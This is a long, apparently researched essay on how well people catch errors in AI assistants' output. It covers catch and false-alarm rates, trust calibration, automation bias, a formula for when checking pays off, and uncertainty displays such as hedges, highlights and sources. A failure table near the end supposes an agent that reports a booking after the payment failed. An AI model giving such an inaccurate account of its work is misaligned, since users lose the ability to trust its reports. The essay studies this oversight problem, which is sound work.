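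Human review has done much better elsewhere. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinics, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The difference may be due to the kind of error. A misheard word often makes nonsense of a sentence, which a reader can spot without remembering the consultation. A language model is more likely to write a sensible sentence about something the patient never said.

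### Correct answers that people reject

These catch rates should be read alongside a false alarm rate, the share of correct work that people reject. Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured both in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true at some point in a program. The programmers accurately judged 74 percent of the correct assertions and 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about as confident on one kind as on the other. Plain English explanations did not help overall.

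The experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Dratsch and colleagues allow a similar comparison. For the students, the table uses cases where the assistant disagreed with them in their first conversation, before it had any record.

| Experiment | Right despite a wrong answer from the AI | Wrong despite a correct answer from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers judging assertions (Kaufman and Murali) | 49% | 26% |
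| Students, first conversation (Jones and colleagues) | 43% | 16% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 20% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists (same experiment) | 46% | 18% |

Radiologists had more than two ratings to choose from, so some who rejected a wrong suggestion will have chosen another wrong rating. Their figures therefore understate how often they noticed something wrong. The programmers and students could tell good output from bad, but not well.

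Errors are also much more common in these experiments than most users would tolerate. The chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' study was wrong half the time, and the suggestions given to the radiologists were wrong in 30 percent of the main set. If the programmers' rates held for an agent that gets 50 assertions in 1,000 wrong, users would catch about 25 of the errors and reject about 247 correct assertions, or about ten for every error caught. People would soon become less suspicious, and their catch rate would presumably fall too.

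Measured error rates in real products depend partly on how reviewers judge errors. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes. Between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on how strict the standard was. Changing only the AI reviewers' instructions raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Before a clinic can measure what share of errors its physicians catch, it has to decide what counts as an error.

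### The paradox of AI fluency

Chat logs show what happens when users choose their own tasks, whereas experiments assign them. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) extended their earlier study to about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the user's skill with AI in each one, from minimal to high. They based their main results on about 21,000 conversations, leaving out two large groups of near-identical requests.

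The most fluent users' conversations contained at least one failure 64 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the least fluent. But every failure went unreported in only 22 percent of the most fluent users' failed conversations, compared with 86 percent for the least fluent. The most fluent users also set harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof argue that fluent users push back and refine their requests, which exposes failures and helps them recover.

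The paradox depends partly on how one counts unreported failures. Out of 100 conversations, the least fluent users had about 21 with only unreported failures, and the most fluent had about 14. This difference is smaller than the drop from 86 to 22 percent suggests. About 12 more of the fluent users' conversations contained both failures they reacted to and failures they didn't. Including those, unreported failures occurred in about 26 of the fluent users' conversations and 21 of the least fluent users'. Fluent users may have missed just as many problems, while catching many others on harder tasks.

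A deeper objection is that the measures of fluency and failure visibility overlap. The model judged fluency from the conversation, and passive acceptance of the AI's replies was the strongest marker of low fluency. A failure counted as visible if the user reacted to it. A complaint about a bad answer is therefore likely both to raise the user's fluency rating and to make the failure count as visible. A user who spots the error, says nothing and looks it up elsewhere scores badly on both measures. Potts and Sudhof found that fluency still predicted visible failures after they controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but those adjustments don't remove the overlap.

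Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined whether people question polished work less, using 9,830 conversations of several exchanges with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about one in eight, Claude produced an "artifact" such as a document, an app or code. Users in those conversations gave more direction. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1).

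These differences are small, and Anthropic offers several explanations. A finished look may discourage questions. Users may also care less about factual precision in a web page than in a legal analysis, or they may test the result somewhere that Claude's logs don't cover. In the experiment with the coding agent, participants often took passing checks as proof of correctness, which makes it plausible that a finished look discourages questions. Most of them also tested the code, so users in Anthropic's data could have tested their results outside the logs.

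### Skill and the choice of task

If skilled users notice more errors, that could be because skill helps them detect errors or because they choose tasks that they know how to check. These explanations are hard to separate using chat logs. For example, a programmer who asks for code in a language she knows has the skill to spot errors and has also chosen a task she can check.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners caught 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The study assigned the tasks, so participants' choice of tasks can't explain the trend. The groups at either end were tiny, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the percentages correspond to about 2 catches in 12 tasks and 8 in 14. But the radiologists show the same pattern on a fixed set of images. Knowledge of the subject does seem to help people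 detect errors, although more experienced people may also differ in other ways, such as taking more care.

The evidence that skill with AI helps people notice errors is weaker. Participants who often used AI agents were no better at catching the planted defects than those who seldom did. Yazan and colleagues found a benefit from knowing more about chatbots, but participants rated their own knowledge. Axios' *America's next class war* (2026) reports that experienced users got better results in Anthropic's analysis of over a million conversations, but those users may have given better instructions or made easier requests rather than caught more errors.

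Experts don't necessarily choose work that is easy to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Experts are better at finding errors, but they may also have more work to check. Their expertise is also limited to their own field, and people often consult an assistant because a question lies outside theirs.

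## Trust calibration: when people check and when they stop

People who can find an error won't necessarily look for one. The traveller can read a date, but she will probably open the ticket only if she has some doubt about the assistant or opening it takes almost no effort.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. Either can occur without the other. A traveller with four minutes to catch a train may act on an answer she doubts. Another may trust the assistant but still look up the fare herself because she knows the railway's site well.

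Attitudes can also poorly predict how closely people monitor a machine. In an experiment Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4 percent of an automated system's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting it when it would have helped. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. A traveller who phones the railway to confirm every booking is close to disuse, since she could make the booking in the same call.

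### Right on average, wrong about refunds

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. A user whose trust is well calibrated for the system as a whole can still trust a particular answer too much or too little.

Suppose the traveller asks her assistant 100 questions over a year and correctly believes that it is right 84 percent of the time (these numbers are invented).

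| Kind of question | Answers | Right | Wrong | Her trust in each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train times | 80 | 76 (95%) | 4 | 84% |
| Refund rules | 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 | 84% |
| All | 100 | 84 (84%) | 16 | 84% |

The user slightly distrusts the agent's train times and greatly overtrusts its refund rules. If she has time to check 20 answers, she will check about three wrong ones by picking at random, or 12 by picking the 20 answers about refunds.

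Lee and See name three qualities that her trust lacks. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and hers stays at 84 percent while the assistant's accuracy ranges from 40 to 95 percent. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system, and temporal specificity means that it follows changes in capability over time. Users of Claude Code needed temporal specificity in March 2026, when the tool no longer worked as it had in February.

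People can trust some parts of a system more than others (functional specificity) when the parts are easy to tell apart. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller reduced operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. A chat assistant makes this distinction harder because it answers questions about timetables and refunds in the same window and the same confident tone.

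### When a check is worth its cost

A user who cares only about her own time should check an answer when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* is the loss she would avoid by finding it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds half of all errors, and each missed error wastes an hour. Checking then saves time only if the error rate is above 3 ÷ (0.5 × 60), or 10 percent. If the assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, a three-minute check saves an average of 0.6 minutes, so the user is right to skip it.

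Over 500 tasks, that sensible policy still leaves ten errors, and she loses ten hours to them. Checking everything would take 25 hours and save five. The ten errors therefore don't show that she was careless, but they do mean that other people can't rely on her to catch every error.

The break-even rate depends heavily on the other numbers.

| What changes | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
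| The check finds 90% of errors | 5.6% |
| The check takes 30 seconds | 1.7% |
| A missed error costs a 40-hour working week | 0.25% |
| The check finds only 5% of errors | 100% |

When an assistant errs 2 percent of the time, even a much better check isn't worth three minutes, but a faster one is worthwhile. The last row applies to people who can't judge the answer. Rereading the assistant's explanation of fare conditions is almost useless to someone who doesn't understand them, whatever the error rate.

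The formula leaves out false alarms. If checking also led the user to reject 5 percent of correct answers, and each rejection wasted ten minutes, the break-even rate would rise from 10 to about 11.5 percent.

Lee and See mention a similar balance, between the effort of looking and the chance of a failure, as an alternative explanation for poor monitoring. The gauge experiments suggested that people do not weigh these very well, but the formula shows why they should not be judged against perfect attention.

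### Rare losses and other people's losses

Even when errors are rare, users should check for them if a single error would have serious consequences. If one task in 1,000 goes wrong and wastes 200 hours, a three-minute check that finds half of the errors saves an average of six minutes per task, so it is worth doing every time.

Her own experience will probably suggest the opposite. About 74 percent of people who do 300 such tasks would never encounter an error. They would spend 15 hours checking and find nothing, and they could reasonably conclude that they had wasted their time. They would need figures from many other users to know that the checks are worthwhile.

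The formula also treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a sure loss of the average amount. A person who could not recover from the large loss has reason to check more than the formula implies, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

The calculation changes again when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose an assistant drafts an invitation to 20 colleagues. It gets the time wrong in 2 percent of cases, and each colleague then loses half an hour. A three-minute check that catches half of these errors saves the colleagues an average of six minutes in total. The sender spends three minutes and saves none of her own, so she may skip a check that the group would want her to make.

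The company that makes the assistant is in a similar position to the sender, but on a larger scale. A check that isn't worth three minutes of each user's time might be worth building into the product once. However, the company may not be harmed by the errors either.

### Bainbridge's ironies

When an assistant rarely errs, checking its work is a poor use of time, and users get less practice at it. Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. After months of watching a machine do the work, the operator must step in when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

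A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure that it is working. If the system considers more factors than a person can, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She also doubts the traditional remedy of making operators keep a log, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Twelve years later, the officers of the Royal Majesty copied coordinates from a screen that also showed that the satellite signal was lost.

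The same thing could happen with assistants. Developers are likely to fix the errors that users notice and report, so the remaining errors will tend to be harder to notice. An assistant that no longer confuses Thursday with Friday may still misapply a fare condition, and a traveller who has not read fare conditions for two years will find that hard to spot. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, but consumers get almost no training.

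This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies only partly to language models. They still sometimes fail at tasks people find easy, so some of the remaining errors will be obvious to anyone who checks.

A good reply to Bainbridge is that total harm can fall even as people get worse at catching errors. Suppose an old assistant gets 100 tasks in 1,000 wrong and its users catch 60 percent of the errors, so 40 get through. A new assistant gets 20 in 1,000 wrong and its complacent users catch 20 percent of the errors, so 16 get through.

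This argument fails if the 16 remaining errors are, on average, more than two and a half times as harmful as the earlier 40, because they would then do more harm in total. It also hardly applies to someone who needs every error caught. But for ordinary bookings and questions, a falling catch rate is not by itself a reason to prefer the older assistant.

### How trust changes with experience

Lee and See describe trust as having inertia. A fault lowers an operator's trust most at first, and its effect then fades roughly exponentially. Equations that model trust this way accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. People who start with an unreliable system continue to trust it less after it improves, and they may use it too little to notice the improvement.

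A small fault with unpredictable effects can damage trust more than a large, constant one, because people learn to work around an error they can predict. If the assistant always gave arrival times ten minutes early, the traveller could add ten minutes.

People can adjust their trust only in response to errors they notice, which makes silent failures a serious problem. Suppose an assistant is wrong 12 percent of the time and the user checks every answer, which is worthwhile under the earlier formula. Her checks find half of the errors, so she sees a failure rate of 6 percent. If she believes that is the true rate, she will conclude that checking isn't worth it and stop. She will then notice even fewer errors and trust the assistant more. Lee and See describe this loop, in which people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

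Even errors that people see may change their behaviour only a little. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and getting one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the observed success rate |
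|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column shows the value of a try, which is the reward multiplied by the observed success rate. It falls by 20 cents from top to bottom, while the bids fall by only six cents. This looks like low resolution, because a large difference in performance produced a small difference in reliance. It does not look like overtrust, because the average bid was below the value of a try at every error rate.

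This weak response has reasonable explanations. Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool, so some of their doubts may have been about themselves. Ten attempts are also a small sample, so it makes sense not to abandon earlier beliefs because of them. But the experiment showed participants each result and then a summary, which made errors far easier to count than in ordinary use. Silent failures would presumably affect reliance even less.

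Average bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and those who saw errors on hard ones ($0.25), although Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more.

### Automation bias in recent experiments

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security audits that also reviews research on people, describes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A traveller who buys a ticket because her assistant wrongly calls it refundable makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a rail strike because the assistant never mentioned it makes an error of omission.

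Recent experiments have found automation bias alongside an overall benefit from AI. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants made decisions, read a language model's analysis, and could then revise their decisions. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent. A small Llama model had the highest rate of harmful influence, at 6.6 percent. Some participants said they changed their minds after the analysis drew attention to one striking detail or made a possible loss more vivid.

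*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people judging medical images with AI help. Their performance generally improved, but automation bias "in its purest form" occurred about 7 percent of the time. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seems to have made it more severe. There were few cases, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect on frequency.

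These results support the reply to Bainbridge, at least for the tasks tested. They are also compatible with the radiologists' much worse results when the suggested rating was wrong, because an AI that is usually right can improve average accuracy and still mislead most people when it is wrong.

Nobody seems to have established whether language models cause more automation bias than older software. *Augmentation or erosion?* says they plausibly could, because fluent language can convey more confidence than an answer warrants, but the studies it reviews did not test this directly.

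The evidence that effort matters is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Both findings fit the checking formula, though some participants in the experiment may have noticed an error and decided that it wasn't worth correcting.

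Habit seems to matter as well, as Yazan and colleagues' experiment with chatbot answers suggested, and the formula leaves it out.

### What people do as the stakes rise

If people weigh the loss from an error, they should treat an assistant's work more carefully when the stakes are higher. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. A language model rated the stakes of each conversation on four levels, based on whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much damage it could do. It also classified the main way each user treated Claude's output.

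Users took the output without changes in 21 percent of conversations at the lowest stakes, and this share fell steadily to 13 percent at the highest. Average conversation length rose from 6.5 to 12.4 turns over the same range. Shao and colleagues conclude that users engage more deeply as the consequences grow.

That is true of verbatim use, but the more active responses peak before the highest level. The share of conversations in which users mainly reworked the output rose from 46 to 49 to 60 percent across the first three levels, then fell to 52 percent at the highest. Critique, in which the user challenges the output and asks for specific changes, peaked at 18 percent at the second-lowest level and was at most about 13 percent at the highest, based on the other reported shares.

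Asking for explanations or more detail accounts for much of the difference. It was the main response in 11 percent of conversations at the second-highest level and 21 percent at the highest. Shao and colleagues interpret this as close scrutiny before relying on the output. It could equally mean that users did not understand the subject well enough to criticise the answer, and an explanation from Claude is not an independent check on that answer.

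The kind of task may also explain part of the pattern. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, about 24 percent. People who ask about a contract may want to understand their position, while people who ask for a business plan have a draft to rework.

The classifications call for some caution because they were only weakly tested. The researchers labelled ten sample conversations for each category and revised the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on all ten. The logs also don't record whether a user took the answer to a lawyer afterwards. The data exclude Anthropic's agent products, so they can't be used to tell whether people check an expensive booking more closely than a cheap one.

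### Warnings, training and forced reflection

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer. It may lower a user's trust, but it doesn't help her judge whether the answer about refund rules or the one about train times is more likely to be wrong. It also may not change her behaviour. If the warning doubles her estimate of the error rate from 2 to 4 percent, a three-minute check is still not worthwhile when the break-even rate is 10 percent.

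Training has a mixed record. In the trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, physicians with AI training were still vulnerable to flawed advice. Practising the task itself looks more promising. In an experiment described by Lee and See, people supervised an automated engine display while doing other work, and those who took over the monitoring for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. Bainbridge had similarly suggested in 1983 that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. A traveller could likewise book an occasional ticket herself, though few people will volunteer to do this.

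If a company planted errors to keep its users alert, they might stop trusting the system. Bainbridge advises against artificially increasing a system's failure rate for this reason. She cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

Forced reflection, which requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. The review also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

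Forced reflection takes time on every task, including those the AI would have got right. If it adds two minutes to each of 500 tasks, and the AI gets ten of them wrong, with each error wasting an hour, the user spends almost 17 hours to save at most ten. Forced reflection makes more sense for a doctor reading a scan, because a mistake could be very serious and the doctor can form an opinion first. Someone who asks an agent to compare 40 hotels can't commit to an answer in advance without doing the work they wanted to avoid.

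Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page also requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I.

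An assistant that books train tickets is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 probably won't protect the traveller. Even where Article 14 applies, its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, according to the legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act*. The experiment with 2,784 people supports the point about design, because participants left more errors uncorrected when corrections took more work, and reminding them about automation bias would not have reduced that work.

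## Expressing uncertainty in words, numbers and highlights

The traveller's assistant could mark the answers most likely to be wrong instead of attaching the same general warning to every answer. For example, it could give a train time plainly but add, "I'm not sure this fare is refundable." This works only if the assistant's measure of uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for right ones and the mark prompts the traveller to check.

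### Where a measure of uncertainty can come from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used these probabilities to score each word's uncertainty as one minus its probability. If a model writes "refundable" with a probability of 0.6, the word scores 0.4.

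A model's word probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. "You can get a refund" and "The fare is refundable" mean the same thing, but a model that could write either divides its probability between them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by limiting the model to a few fixed options. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

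Outside developers often can't see these probabilities. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports that the most capable agents in use expose no such internal signals. It proposes having a second model estimate the agent's uncertainty from its written output alone. On two coding benchmarks, this method reduced the rate of execution errors by 6 to 8 percentage points.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although it was told to answer only if it knew. Disagreement like this is a useful clue, but the method misses any error that the model repeats every time. It also takes a lot of computation for agents, because every step of a long task needs several attempts.

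The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the stated confidence may be uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models reported 94 percent confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

Agents also overestimate their chances of completing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents succeeded in 35 percent of tasks with GPT-5.2 Codex, 27 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 and 22 percent with Gemini 3 Pro, but all of them predicted higher rates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several models became more overconfident as they progressed through a task, and that reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their success.

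### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, 70 percent of the answers an assistant gives with 70 percent confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose two assistants each answer the same ten questions and get seven right.

| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
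|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Assistant B | 90% | 40% | 0.19 | 1 |

Assistant A's confidence is right on average, but it doesn't help users find the wrong answers. A user with time to check three answers would find 0.9 errors on average, the same as if she picked them at random. With assistant B, she would find every error by checking the three answers marked 40 percent.

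To compute the calibration error, one groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. For assistant B, this gives 0.7 × |0.9 − 1| + 0.3 × |0.4 − 0| = 0.19. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

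Calibration is the easier of the two to repair. If assistant B's "40 percent" answers are right less than 40 percent of the time, its developers can relabel them with a lower number. Relabelling can't separate assistant A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all carry the same number.

### What models know and what people think they know

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers with the model's usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

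The models' internal confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers with a discrimination score of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it.

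In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They were more confident in answers that expressed more certainty and in those with longer explanations, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling the two apart (discrimination) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the answer came with only a statement of certainty.

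Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This simulation reused existing ratings, so no participant used an assistant that adjusted its wording this way.

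Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, even in the matched subset. Most lacked the specialised knowledge to improve on the model's answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only users who can find a better one, as the traveller can by looking up the fare on the railway's site.

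These models are old, and the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the exact gaps may differ for current models. The effect of length probably depends more on readers than on the model, so there is less reason to think it has disappeared.

### Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but"

In September 2023, researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI, while the rest saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. They could also follow links and search the web. In one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

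Participants answered 63.9 percent of questions correctly when the AI never hedged and 72.8 percent when it used first-person hedges. With impersonal hedges, they answered 67.9 percent correctly, which was not a statistically significant improvement over no hedging. People without AI did best, at 74.2 percent, though they would presumably have compared less well if the AI had usually been right.

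The group shown first-person hedges accepted 56 percent of wrong answers without a hedge and 48 percent of those with one. They rejected 8 percent of right answers without a hedge and 11 percent of those with one. Impersonal hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 67 to 52 percent but raised rejection of right answers from 5 to 17 percent. These breakdowns were exploratory, so the difference between the two kinds of hedge needs confirmation.

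The hedges helped even though they did not reliably mark the wrong answers. One likely reason is that they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web themselves for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged answers.

### Numbers and highlights

Villavicencio and colleagues adapted this design to test more detailed displays. They divided 192 people into four groups and gave them eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were again wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the model's arguments with a score for each, and the fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

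None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 percent. Word highlights made people agree with the AI more often overall. With the diagram, participants opened links to check answers for an estimated 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent without it. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for other sources. That would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but the researchers did not select answers with reliable scores, because they wanted to reflect how current methods behave.

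Highlights worked much better in an experiment with 120 people in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Participants used an AI search tool to choose the car with more cargo space for its length. In some groups, the tool highlighted measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50 percent or less. On a comparison that the tool tended to get wrong, 26 percent of people chose correctly without highlights, 53 percent with red highlights, and 58 percent with red for low confidence and green for high confidence. Accuracy on easy comparisons was about the same in all groups.

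These highlights marked a number that mattered to the decision and that participants could check with another query. The researchers had also arranged for errors to carry low confidence, and gave the model the correct measurements for any later query. The experiment therefore shows what people do with a good signal and an easy check, but not how often real assistants provide either. Another limitation is that the model was GPT-3.

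People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, even though it looks more exact than a highlight. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users about confidence displays. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was right. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

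Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers displayed with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. This effect did not detectably depend on whether the answer was correct. Participants also barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63.

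The sample was large, but participants only rated a picture. They had no decision to make and nothing to click, so the effects on checking could be larger than these small effects on opinion.

### Sources and contradictions

A source lets the user check an answer without relying on the model's own estimate of its accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

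The table compares these results with those from the two experiments on medical questions. The figures for hedges cover only the answers that contained a hedge.

| Experiment | What people saw | Accepted a wrong answer | Rejected a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | No hedges in any answer | 67% | 12% |
| | "I'm not sure, but" | 48% | 11% |
| | "It's unclear, but" | 52% | 17% |
| Scores and highlights | No uncertainty display | 52% | 17% |
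| | One score for the answer | 55% | 23% |
| | A score for each argument | 52% | 18% |
| | Highlighted words | 57% | 11% |
| Explanations and sources | Answer only | 78% | 33% |
| | Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| | Sources | 68% | 27% |
| | Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

The experiments used different questions, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, whereas sources alone made them accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer correct ones. When people saw an explanation with the sources, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they saw only the answer.

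Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI gave a wrong answer with links, participants who opened one answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim weakly, so an assistant with poor sources could make matters worse.

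Contradictions in an explanation can reveal an error without any special display. One wrong answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still accepted 70 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues did not create the contradictions deliberately, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

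### Errors made with confidence

A serious objection to all these displays is that many silent failures involve no uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *HACK* (2025) distinguishes these errors from cases in which a model is certain because it lacks the right information. In either case, accurately displaying the model's certainty would make the wrong answer look reliable.

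An agent's mistakes can also come from outside the model. The following table sorts some failures that could affect the traveller. The sorting follows from how uncertainty measures work, but no experiment has tested the full list.

| Failure | Could an uncertainty display reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant guesses at a refund rule | Often, because repeated guesses would differ |
| It knows only an old refund rule | Seldom, because it would repeat the old rule |
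| It can't tell which Friday she means | Yes, if it shows its doubt before buying |
| It enters Thursday instead of Friday | Only if the two dates had similar probabilities |
| It compares trains when she wanted the cheapest way to travel | Seldom, because it can be certain of every price |
| The speech software mishears the day | Only if that software passes on its own uncertainty |
| The timetable service returns last month's times | Seldom, because the assistant copies them correctly |
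| The payment fails and it reports a booking | Seldom, if it has taken the payment for granted |

The failures in the lower half of the table need a different kind of evidence, such as the railway's own record of the booking.

A display that reveals only some failures can still be useful. The traveller's assistant gave 12 wrong answers about refunds in a year. If it had marked half of them, she would have had reason to check those six, but she might also have trusted the other six more because they were unmarked.

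In the 2023 experiment, hedging some answers did not make people more likely to accept wrong answers that had no hedge. People who saw impersonal hedges on some answers accepted 67 percent of the unhedged wrong answers, the same share as people who never saw a hedge. People who saw first-person hedges accepted 56 percent. But each participant answered only eight questions, and someone who has used an assistant for months may have learned to treat an unhedged answer as safe.

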